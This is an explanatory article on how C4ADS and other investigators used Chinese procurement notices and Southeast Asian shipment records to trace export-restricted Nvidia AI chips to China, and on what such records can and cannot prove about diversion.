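# How C4ADS traced Nvidia chips to China with public records, and what such records can show

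## What did C4ADS report, and which chips are restricted?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a company in California. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. To send a restricted chip to China, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress at the start of December 2026 that some chips had ended up in China anyway. His defence, as Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), was that Nvidia did not know.

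On 9 September 2026, C4ADS, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., published *Covert Compute*, a report by Mishel Kondi that draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. *Covert Compute* uses public records to describe three pathways through which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach Chinese end users (C4ADS, 2026). A chip is restricted if it needs a US licence to go to China under the rules in force on the date of export. The end user is the organisation that uses the chip, as opposed to the firms that buy, ship or resell it along the way.

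### C4ADS and its way of working

C4ADS began as the Center for Advanced Defense Studies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its mission as detecting, disrupting and defeating transnational illicit networks. It uses open-source analysis, meaning research on material that outsiders can lawfully obtain, and has no power to subpoena companies, seize shipments or enter data centres. WCO News' *Using open data to combat transnational criminal networks*, an older article in the magazine of the World Customs Organization, lists digitised public records and news in many languages among the sources for this kind of analysis.

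The organisation had already tried these methods on AI chips in August 2024, when it supported an investigation by the *New York Times*. C4ADS reports that it searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents (tenders, award notices and contracts for public purchases) for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them. It identified 12 buyers with ties to the Chinese state. Several were on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence, which is often refused. Others were large universities or research laboratories.

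C4ADS then searched trade data and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan, with markings that indicated restricted Nvidia chips inside. The same company had sent similar server hardware to a consignee in Beijing (the party named as receiver of the goods). The records did not show that any of the servers sent to Beijing were the ones imported from Taiwan.

C4ADS also openly takes a side. In the same 2024 statement, it promised to keep working to undermine China's access to products that enable mass surveillance. That is no reason to doubt the documents it finds, but it is a reason to consider them separately from the conclusions C4ADS draws.

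### Three pathways and three figures

In one pathway that *Covert Compute* describes, Chinese universities and research institutes directly bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In another, which runs through Asian trade networks, C4ADS counted 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

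The remaining pathway involves the buyer's ownership. According to Bloomberg and *New York Times* reporting cited by C4ADS, Megaspeed International imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced owners who "may have ties" to China. In November 2026, after C4ADS published its report, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over concerns about diversion to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026).

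Adding these figures together would be a mistake. The 56 are individual chips that reached Chinese buyers. The 50 are shipments partway along the supply chain, each of which may hold anything from a single card to a pallet of servers. A chip that passed through Malaysia in 2025 and then went to a Chinese university could appear in both counts. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything one company brought into Southeast Asia, whether or not any of it went further. That is more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments, so it would make up almost all of a combined total, even though it does not on its own show that any chip reached China.

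C4ADS's wording also varies in strength. Its summary opens with the unqualified claim that restricted chips "continue to reach China", but C4ADS uses "likely" when it introduces the pathways and "may" in its claim about Megaspeed's owners. The qualified wording reflects the evidence better. C4ADS adds that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it looked at only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention by name. This reasoning about the method is convincing, provided that the chips it counted were restricted when they left for China, but it doesn't show how large the undercount is.

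C4ADS released part of this material earlier, in a July 2026 fact sheet on university purchases that it described as part of a larger investigation. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives the same figures, 56 chips and $1.7 million, and the exact period of the contracts, 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Both documents come from one investigation, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

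### Why the United States controls AI chips

The controls target computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that they are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. By its figures, training GPT-4 took around 25,000 GPUs, and a single leading model might need millions by 2030. A country that cannot buy that many chips will struggle to train such models. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border, unlike algorithms or the people who write them.

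BIS gives military and domestic-security reasons for the restrictions. In a rule reproduced by FR Tracker, a site that republishes US regulations, the agency lists electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and mass surveillance among the uses of advanced AI. It also cites a 2024 assessment by US intelligence agencies that China is pursuing AI for surveillance and intelligent weapons. C4ADS's fact sheet gives similar reasons but puts more weight on surveillance of ethnic and religious minorities and political dissidents.

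### How the rules grew

Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that the US government had sent it a letter requiring a licence to sell its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. A general rule followed in October, covering chips that reached set thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips.

The speed test remains in later rules as "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, which the A100 slightly exceeded with a TPP of just under 5,000.

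Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips without reducing their calculating speed. The A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100, exceeded the speed threshold but fell below the one for data exchange, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. The new rule also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card fast enough for AI work.

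Nvidia then released the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400, just under the new limits. The government halted sales of that chip too in April 2025, but reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 still required a licence in October 2025, and BIS had approved only limited quantities, according to *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

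| Chip | Approximate TPP | Restricted for China since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | August 2022 (letter), October 2022 (rule) | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,800 | August 2022 (letter), October 2022 (rule) | Licence needed |
| A800 | 5,000 | October 2023 | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | October 2023 | Licence needed |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | November 2023 | Licence needed |
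| H20 | 2,400 | April 2025 | Licence needed |
| H200 | 15,800 | Its launch | Licence needed; BIS reviews case by case; Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November |
| Blackwell (B200) | 36,000 | Its launch | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

The presence of an Nvidia chip in China is weak evidence of an export violation unless one knows the model and when it arrived. An A800 that a university bought in 2025 could have entered China lawfully in the summer of 2023 and sat in a warehouse. That could not explain an A100 made in 2024. The lawful trade was also large. In 2025 three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which argued against letting the orders go through.

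### The H200 exception

Until the end of 2025, BIS reviewed applications for the chips at the top of this range under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant made an unusually strong case. According to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25% fee. The official text, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026 and moves chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review.

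To meet the conditions, the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips over a network.

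On performance alone, every chip in the table except the Blackwell would qualify for case-by-case review. However, the cap tied to American sales would allow few exports of a chip like the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In late 2025, Washington was debating whether to allow sales to China of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. Even that chip would be too fast for case-by-case review. IFP put its processing power at more than 12 times that of the H20, which implies a TPP above 28,000.

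The most important limit for the pathways C4ADS describes is that the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial when the same chips go to China from a third country, such as an H200 shipped from Malaysia to Shenzhen, and when they are sold to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the sales would help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term, and that they did not appear to be slowing China's effort to replace American chips with its own.

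In practice, few chips shipped for months. Records released by a House committee show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, some deliveries were arriving under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

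Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Most of those chips are very unlikely to be part of the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price.

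Licensed H200s cannot explain what C4ADS found, because the contracts in its data run only to 15 January 2026, the day the new policy took effect, and the shipments date from 2023 to 2025. The same kind of search will be harder to interpret from the second half of 2026 onward, because an H200 in a Chinese tender may then be a lawful import.

### The November 2026 rule

The controls changed again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

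The same rule covers remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments. Remote access leaves no customs record, so the trade data in *Covert Compute* could not have captured it.

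### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Server makers then build them into servers, often with eight GPUs in each. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven such servers. A finished server may go straight to a large customer or pass through a distributor and one or more resellers, sometimes in several countries.

Chips usually reach buyers in China inside other equipment. In April 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that 10 Chinese entities had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The servers came from resellers, according to investingLive's summary of the report. A server's brand identifies the company that built it, but that company may not have dealt with the final buyer or known about the sale.

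Public records arise at only some points along this route:

- When a server crosses a border, someone files a customs declaration. In countries where such data become available to outsiders, the declaration turns into a shipment record, which usually gives the sender, the receiver, the goods, the quantity, the value and the date.
- When a trader or data-centre operator sets up a company, it files papers with a registry. These may identify its directors and shareholders.
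- When a Chinese public body buys equipment, it often has to publish a tender or an award notice. A private Chinese company has no such duty, which is one reason why universities and state institutes are so prominent in this kind of research.

There is often no public record between these points. When one firm resells chips to another in the same city, only those two firms see the invoice. The public rarely sees the licence applications that BIS holds; the House committee's November 2026 release was unusual.

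Transshipment means sending goods through an intermediate country. It is an ordinary part of world trade, and sending a server from Taiwan to Australia through a Malaysian port breaks no rule. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, use or country for which its export was not authorised. For example, a Malaysian data centre might buy servers lawfully and then resell them to a firm in Shenzhen without a licence. Reselling them to a prohibited customer in Malaysia would also be diversion, even though the servers would not cross a border.

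Before November 2026, a shipment of chips to Malaysia generally needed no licence unless the buyer was part of a Chinese company. To outsiders, the first leg of a smuggling route could therefore look exactly like a normal sale, and it could in fact have been legal. Sending the chips on to China did require a licence, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

C4ADS's heading for its 50 shipments, "Diversion and/or Transshipment", leaves open whether they were diverted, but the text beneath it calls them "diverted". To justify that word, an investigator has to know that the goods were restricted chips, that they went on to China or Hong Kong, and that nobody had a licence for the onward leg. A shipment record can help establish the first two, but it doesn't normally show whether a licence existed. It also seldom includes the serial numbers needed to match a server in a Vietnamese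 customs entry to one in a Beijing university's contract.

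## What do Chinese purchasing records show?

C4ADS counted 56 chips in the documents that Chinese public bodies publish about their purchases. These documents usually cover the final sale, from a reseller inside China to the end user. They can show who sold a server, its price and sometimes which chip it contained.

### Why public bodies publish their purchases

China requires disclosure mainly to prevent corruption and waste. The National People's Congress' *Government Procurement Law* (2002) lists the efficient use of public money and "honest and clean government" among its aims. It covers purchases that government departments, public institutions and public organisations make with budget funds, if the goods are in an official catalogue or cost more than a set amount. Buyers need not disclose cheaper purchases outside the catalogue.

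Buyers of restricted chips have little reason to hide their purchases from Chinese readers. US law restricts exporting the chips, but buying and selling them is not illegal in China, as Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024) pointed out in their April Reuters investigation. Leaving the purchases out of public records could cause more trouble, because under China's *Implementing Regulations of the Government Procurement Law* (2015), a buyer that fails to publish a contract faces a warning, and the officials responsible face sanctions.

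A purchase can produce four documents:

- A tender notice invites suppliers to bid. It gives the buyer's name, the budget, the quantity and a short specification.
- An award notice names the winning supplier and the price. It should also give the model, quantity and unit price of the main items, and the buyer has two working days to publish it after choosing the supplier.
- The contract follows within two working days of signing. The buyer may leave out state secrets and commercial secrets.
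- An acceptance certificate records whether the supplier delivered what the contract required.

China's procurement disclosure rules are unusually helpful to outside researchers. The Ministry of Finance's notice *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知* (2015) bars buyers from treating the model, unit price or total price in a contract as a commercial secret. The ministry's *财政部办公厅关于进一步提高政府采购透明度和采购效率相关事项的通知* (2023) also requires buyers to publish changes to a contract.

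The acceptance certificate would be the best evidence that a chip arrived. Buyers must keep it for at least 15 years, but they have no general duty to publish it for goods, so public records usually show only that a supplier promised to deliver. That promise is still somewhat credible, because Chinese law requires the purchasing agency to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before announcing the winner.

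Central bodies publish purchasing information on the China Government Procurement Network, a national website, and local bodies publish it on the site's provincial branches. The ministry's *政府采购信息发布管理办法* (2019) makes both free to read and leaves secret projects to separate rules. The branches only have to copy local projects to the main site if the budget is above 5 million renminbi, so a thorough search has to include the branches.

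### How an analyst reads the records

An analyst generally begins by collecting notices in bulk and searching them for model names such as "A100". This misses some tenders that describe a chip by its memory and speed instead, because the implementing regulations treat insisting on a particular brand as discrimination against suppliers. The analyst then has to work out which products fit the description, which can be difficult even among Nvidia's own chips, since the A100 and A800 calculate equally fast.

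A notice from 17 June 2026 shows both the value of these records and their gaps. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a contract that the Shandong Computing Center, a supercomputing institute on the Entity List, awarded to a Tianjin company for 148,500 renminbi (about $22,000). The notice listed two products, "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", which correspond to an Nvidia graphics card and a small Nvidia desktop computer for AI. But the brand column listed the supplier's own brand, "Yixin", so a search of that column for Nvidia would have missed the purchase.

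The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch" and did not specify whether the card was the standard RTX 5090, which needs a licence for China, or the RTX 5090 D, a version for the Chinese market. The desktop computer is sold openly in China. Radio Free Asia concluded that the centre could not lawfully buy either product because it is on the Entity List. That may be too sweeping, because according to The Wire China, a news magazine, companies in China can legally sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the goods were made outside the United States, fall below certain performance limits and do not contain too many controlled inputs.

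Tenders need to be distinguished from awards. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The request is good evidence that the laboratory wanted the chips, but it doesn't show that any supplier could provide them. McFaul and Bresnick also caution that they cannot tell from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

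The analyst then identifies the buyer and looks for defence links. The clearest test is whether the buyer is on the Entity List. A looser test is whether it has "ties" to the defence industry, which can mean anything from building missiles to having once supplied a shipyard. C4ADS reports that most of the buyers it found had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industrial base. The finding of government ties adds little, since public universities and state institutes have them by definition.

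Investigators often check whether a seller is on Nvidia's list of partners. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 listed partners in China had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia responded that any company can join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us". If so, being on the list is weak evidence that Nvidia supplied a seller. A seller's absence from the list doesn't show that its chips were smuggled, because a small reseller can buy old stock from an authorised one.

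Small resellers are common in these purchases. Reuters described the 11 sellers it identified in 2024 as little-known Chinese retailers. But state-owned enterprises and defence-affiliated research institutions made up eleven of the fifteen top winners of military AI contracts in general, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

### The 56 chips

C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips in contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips cost 11,942,350 renminbi ($1.7 million) in total. The purchases involved universities in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and C4ADS calls this a nationwide pattern. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the purchases.

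The chips were parts of much larger orders. C4ADS describes them as "bundled inside multimillion-dollar contracts", and its fact sheet uses the word "hidden". Bundling makes a chip harder to find, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to conceal it. A university fitting out a laboratory has good reason to buy servers, storage and network equipment together. Chinese rules also encourage this, because a buyer that repeatedly makes similar purchases outside open tendering can be guilty of splitting them up to avoid a tender.

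C4ADS also asserts that the institutions used their academic status to justify imports. This is plausible, since the procurement law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods unless these are unavailable in China or can't be bought there on reasonable terms. A research need could be grounds for an exception. But none of the fact sheet's examples includes such a justification.

Dividing the total value by 56 gives an average of about 213,000 renminbi, or $30,000, per chip. C4ADS does not break the total down by model, so this average is one of the few clues to what the institutions bought. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 that includes prices for comparison.

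| Purchase in 2026 | Chips | Total price (renminbi) | Price per chip (renminbi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,000 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 257,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 | 355,000 |
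| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,000 |

The C4ADS average is between the prices of the A800 and the H100. At Beihang's price, 56 A800s would have cost about 6.8 million renminbi, a little over half the C4ADS total. If that total covers only the chips, and prices in 2025 were similar, at least some of the 56 were more expensive models.

It is impossible to tell which ones. A mix of 42 H100s and 14 A100s would produce roughly the right total, but so would 20 H200s and 36 A100s. Server costs may also account for part of the total. Wuhan University of Technology paid nearly 100,000 renminbi more for a server with one H100 than Shenzhen University paid for each of its H100s. C4ADS does not explain how it separated the value of the chips from the rest of each order. If its total includes some of the surrounding equipment, the 56 could be mostly older A100s and A800s.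 Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 are much cheaper, so they are probably not most of the 56.

### The four published examples

The fact sheet's strongest example is an awarded contract with a named buyer, seller and GPU model, and a quantity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, awarded the contract, which included four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, is a subsidiary of the technology group Tsinghua Unigroup. C4ADS says the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor on 24 June 2026, but that date is at least five months after the contract, so it doesn't establish the supplier's status at the time of the sale.

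Peking University Health Science Center also awarded a contract for a medical AI platform at the People's Hospital. The order consisted of an Nvidia Quantum-2 switch, a Dell storage system and a Huawei server. A switch passes data between machines and contains no GPU. C4ADS includes it because such networking equipment is subject to US controls and lets many chips work together at high speed. That concern is reasonable, but it is separate from the purchase of a restricted AI chip. The Huawei model can hold GPUs, but the fact sheet doesn't list any. C4ADS describes the university's ties to the defence industry as indirect.

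Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but the document doesn't show that it bought them. C4ADS labels it a tender "not yet awarded", so the university could have cancelled the project, changed the specification or failed to find a supplier. The university is linked to defence through a ship-design institute it has supplied, which belongs to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defence manufacturer.

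The remaining example is a facial recognition server that Minzu University of China, a university for ethnic minorities in Beijing, bought for smart classrooms. The fact sheet doesn't name a chip. C4ADS objects to how the server would be used, because the Chinese government has a record of using facial recognition to monitor ethnic minorities. That may be a good reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that a restricted chip reached the university.

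The CAICT case is the only one with both an awarded contract and a stated GPU model and quantity. Readers can't check the total of 56 chips from the fact sheet alone. C4ADS does not state which examples count towards it, and the examples together name only 16 GPUs, including the 12 in the unawarded tender, so at least 40 of the 56 do not appear in any of them. For the first three examples, C4ADS cites its own data holdings, "available upon request", without linking to the notices.

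### Other searches of the same records

Reuters found similar purchases in 2024, but it counted only tenders with an announced winner. A dozen of these, fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, involved restricted chips. They were worth between 71,500 and 1.86 million renminbi each, and none involved more than several dozen restricted chips. These orders are much smaller than the multimillion-dollar contracts that C4ADS describes, so not all purchases are bundled.

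C4ADS's search with the *New York Times* a few months later was much broader but found only 12 buyers. Most of what public bodies buy has nothing to do with AI, so the low count doesn't show that restricted chips were rare. C4ADS searched for servers as well as chip names, which catches more purchases but requires more inference.

In March 2026 Reuters reported that four Chinese universities had bought servers made by Super Micro, an American company, with restricted Nvidia chips inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Harbin Institute of Technology got a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four A100s in March 2026. Both are on the Entity List and belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry. Rallies'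 *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Bought Super Micro Servers with Banned Nvidia A100 Chips* notes that two other institutions had invited bids for similar systems, but that the outcome was unclear.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is the most extensive study of military buyers. It was published by WireScreen, a company that collects Chinese corporate and procurement data. Costello analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and mapped 374 organisations, including military units, universities, state enterprises and intermediaries. He found that American chips were frequently disguised in the records inside servers listed as "domestic" Chinese products, which fits the brand column in the Jinan notice.

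The figure of 374 describes a network of buyers and sellers, not a number of confirmed chip purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, which relays the *New York Times* account of the data, reports about 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units tried to get Nvidia hardware. Some of these attempts have no known result. The period also starts more than three years before the October 2022 rule, so an A100 requested early on may not have needed a licence.

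| Investigation | Records searched | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptista and colleagues, April 2024 | Hundreds of tender documents | Awards after the controls widened in late 2023 | 10 buyers, 11 sellers |
| C4ADS with the *New York Times*, August 2024 | Over 100,000 documents | State-affiliated buyers of restricted chips | 12 buyers |
| Reuters, March 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Purchases in 2025 and 2026 | Super Micro servers with restricted chips | 4 universities |
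| Costello, June 2026 | Over 3,800 military and government records | Organisations involved in procurement | 374 companies |
| C4ADS, July 2026 | Contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 | Restricted chips named in documents | At least 56 chips |
| Baptista, November 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | Purchases and rentals | 20 chips bought outright in the purchases listed above |

These results can't simply be added up, because several investigations cover the same months and may include the same purchases. They also rely on the same official notices, and some use data from the same company, WireScreen. The Wire China used its database, and C4ADS cites it for company ownership and for the Minzu University example. The investigations' agreement makes it very likely that Chinese institutions kept ordering restricted chips, but it is weaker evidence of how many they received.

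The overlap offers a rough test of how complete the C4ADS search was. Harbin Institute of Technology bought its eight A100s in July 2025, within the period C4ADS examined, but Harbin is not among the six cities on the fact sheet. Either the search missed those chips or the list of cities is incomplete. If C4ADS missed them, including them would raise its count by a seventh.

Purchasing records also show rentals, which a count of chips bought leaves out. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, awarded two contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, Baptista reports. Each contract ran for seven months and cost about 441,000 renminbi, almost exactly what the university's management school paid for a single H200 in October. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences received an offer to rent H800s at 10 renminbi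 per chip per hour. The records include little about where the rented servers were, so some of the chips may never have entered China.

### Could the chips be old stock?

Nvidia told Reuters in 2024 that the tenders specified products "exported and widely available before the restrictions" and did not indicate that any of its partners had broken the rules. Super Micro gave a similar answer about its servers and added that the winning suppliers were not known customers. Dell found no evidence that it had shipped servers with the restricted chips to the buyers Reuters named. Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had used older stock.

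The argument was strong at the time for A800s and H800s. Reuters dates the wider embargo to 17 November 2023, three days before the earliest purchase.

By 2025 and 2026 the answer depends much more on the model. Beihang's A100s from March 2026 would have to have reached China by about October 2022, almost three and a half years earlier. Few resellers are likely to have kept new chips unsold for that long while demand was high. Second-hand chips are a better explanation, and a more plausible one as time passes, because data centres sell old equipment when they replace it. An A100 in 2026 cost about a fifth as much as an H200, which is consistent with an ageing product. An award notice has to give the model, quantity and price, but not whether the goods are new or when they entered the country.

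The argument is much weaker for the H100. Nvidia put that chip into full production in September 2022, a month after the restriction, so hardly any could have reached China beforehand. The same applies to second-hand H100s, which also had to enter China at some point. Yet Shenzhen University and Wuhan University of Technology both bought H100s in 2026, and according to WireScreen, Tsinghua University awarded contracts for chips including the H100 between November 2025 and May 2026.

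An H200 cannot be old stock from before the controls, because the chip has needed a licence since its launch. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two in October 2026, after some licensed H200s had reached China, so they could have come from a lawful shipment to another customer. But the relaxed policy kept the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List, which has included the university since 2001. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN finding that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them in recent months.

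For the 56 chips in the C4ADS count, Nvidia's explanation is possible but unproven. Nvidia could once sell all the GPU models in the fact sheet's examples to China without a licence. The average price suggests that some of the 56 were more expensive chips, but those could be H800s, which were also lawful to export until October 2023. A list of the models would make it much easier to tell whether Nvidia's explanation is right.

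Nvidia also argues that the numbers are too small to matter. Its spokesperson John Rizzo told the *New York Times* that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, Tom's Hardware reports. That is fair for training the largest models, but many buyers wanted the chips for smaller jobs. The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s planned to use them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, and a military cybersecurity unit sought A100 servers to crack passwords. Analysts and industry executives told Reuters in 2024 that even a few dozen chips could be useful for training models and advanced research.

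## How do shipment records reveal a route to China?

Unlike purchasing records, trade data can sometimes show when a chip travelled and where it came from. A record of goods crossing a border has a date and usually the sender's name. An A100 that went from Vietnam to Hong Kong in October 2024 is very unlikely to be stock that a Chinese reseller had kept since 2022. The hard parts are establishing that the goods were A100s and finding out where they went after Hong Kong.

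### Bills of lading, customs declarations and statistics

A shipping company issues a bill of lading when it takes charge of cargo. The document serves as a receipt and lists the shipper, the consignee, the ports, and the number and weight of the packages. The description of the goods is often vague and the value may be missing, because a carrier doesn't need a detailed description or a value to move a crate. Airlines issue a similar document, the air waybill. Chips are light and expensive enough to travel by air, so a database built only from ships' documents would miss many of them.

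An importer or exporter files a customs declaration with the government, often through a broker, and customs officers use it to charge duty and look for prohibited goods. It therefore has to give the goods' value, quantity, country of origin and HS code, a number from the international Harmonized System for classifying traded goods.

Governments also publish totals of these declarations by HS code, country and month. The totals are usually free and cover nearly all declared trade, but they don't include company names. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures that put Malaysia's GPU imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* similarly reports that $3.6 billion of GPUs went from Taiwan to Malaysia in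 the first quarter.

Such a jump justifies a closer look at Malaysia, but it doesn't show who bought the hardware or whether any of it left the country again. Much of it could have gone to data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia's accounts don't settle the matter either, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which may not be where the chips went.

To follow particular goods, an investigator needs individual shipment records. Commercial databases compile these from declarations and bills of lading. The most useful fields are:

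- the date of export or import
- the names, and sometimes the addresses, of the exporter and the consignee
- the HS code
- a free-text description, which may include a model or part number
- the quantity and its unit, such as pieces or cartons
- the declared value
- the weight, with or without packaging
- the countries of origin, departure and destination, and sometimes the port or carrier

Few records have all of these.

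### Whose records are on sale?

Companies such as ImportGenius, NBD and 52WMB collect shipment records from many countries and sell access to them. Their coverage depends on what each customs authority makes available, which varies widely among the places that matter for chips.

| Place | Records that name companies | Example of their use |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | On sale | Exports of A100s to Hong Kong |
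| India | On sale | Servers arriving from Malaysia and leaving for Russia |
| Malaysia | On sale | Exports of GPUs to Chengdu |
| Taiwan | The government publishes totals; foreign import records show some of the trade | Rise in exports to Malaysia |
| Hong Kong | Unclear whether reliable records are on sale | Investigators see arrivals through the sender's records |
| Mainland China | Unclear whether reliable records are on sale | Investigators see arrivals through the sender's records, or use tax and purchasing documents |

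Records from one country can partly make up for missing records from another. A Vietnamese import record may name a supplier in Taiwan, and a Vietnamese export record may name a consignee in Beijing. The New York Times used ImportGenius records from Malaysia in this way in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, its work on Megaspeed.

Shipment records tend to trace the chips only as far as Hong Kong. If a firm there trucks them across the border to Shenzhen, neither Vietnam nor Malaysia has a record of it. Reporters have had to find other evidence for that leg. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, a summary of the *New York Times* investigation that C4ADS supported in 2024, mentions a trader who showed reporters evidence of one delivery from Hong Kong to the mainland. The delivery contained more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth $103 million,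 over seven times the value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS later found.

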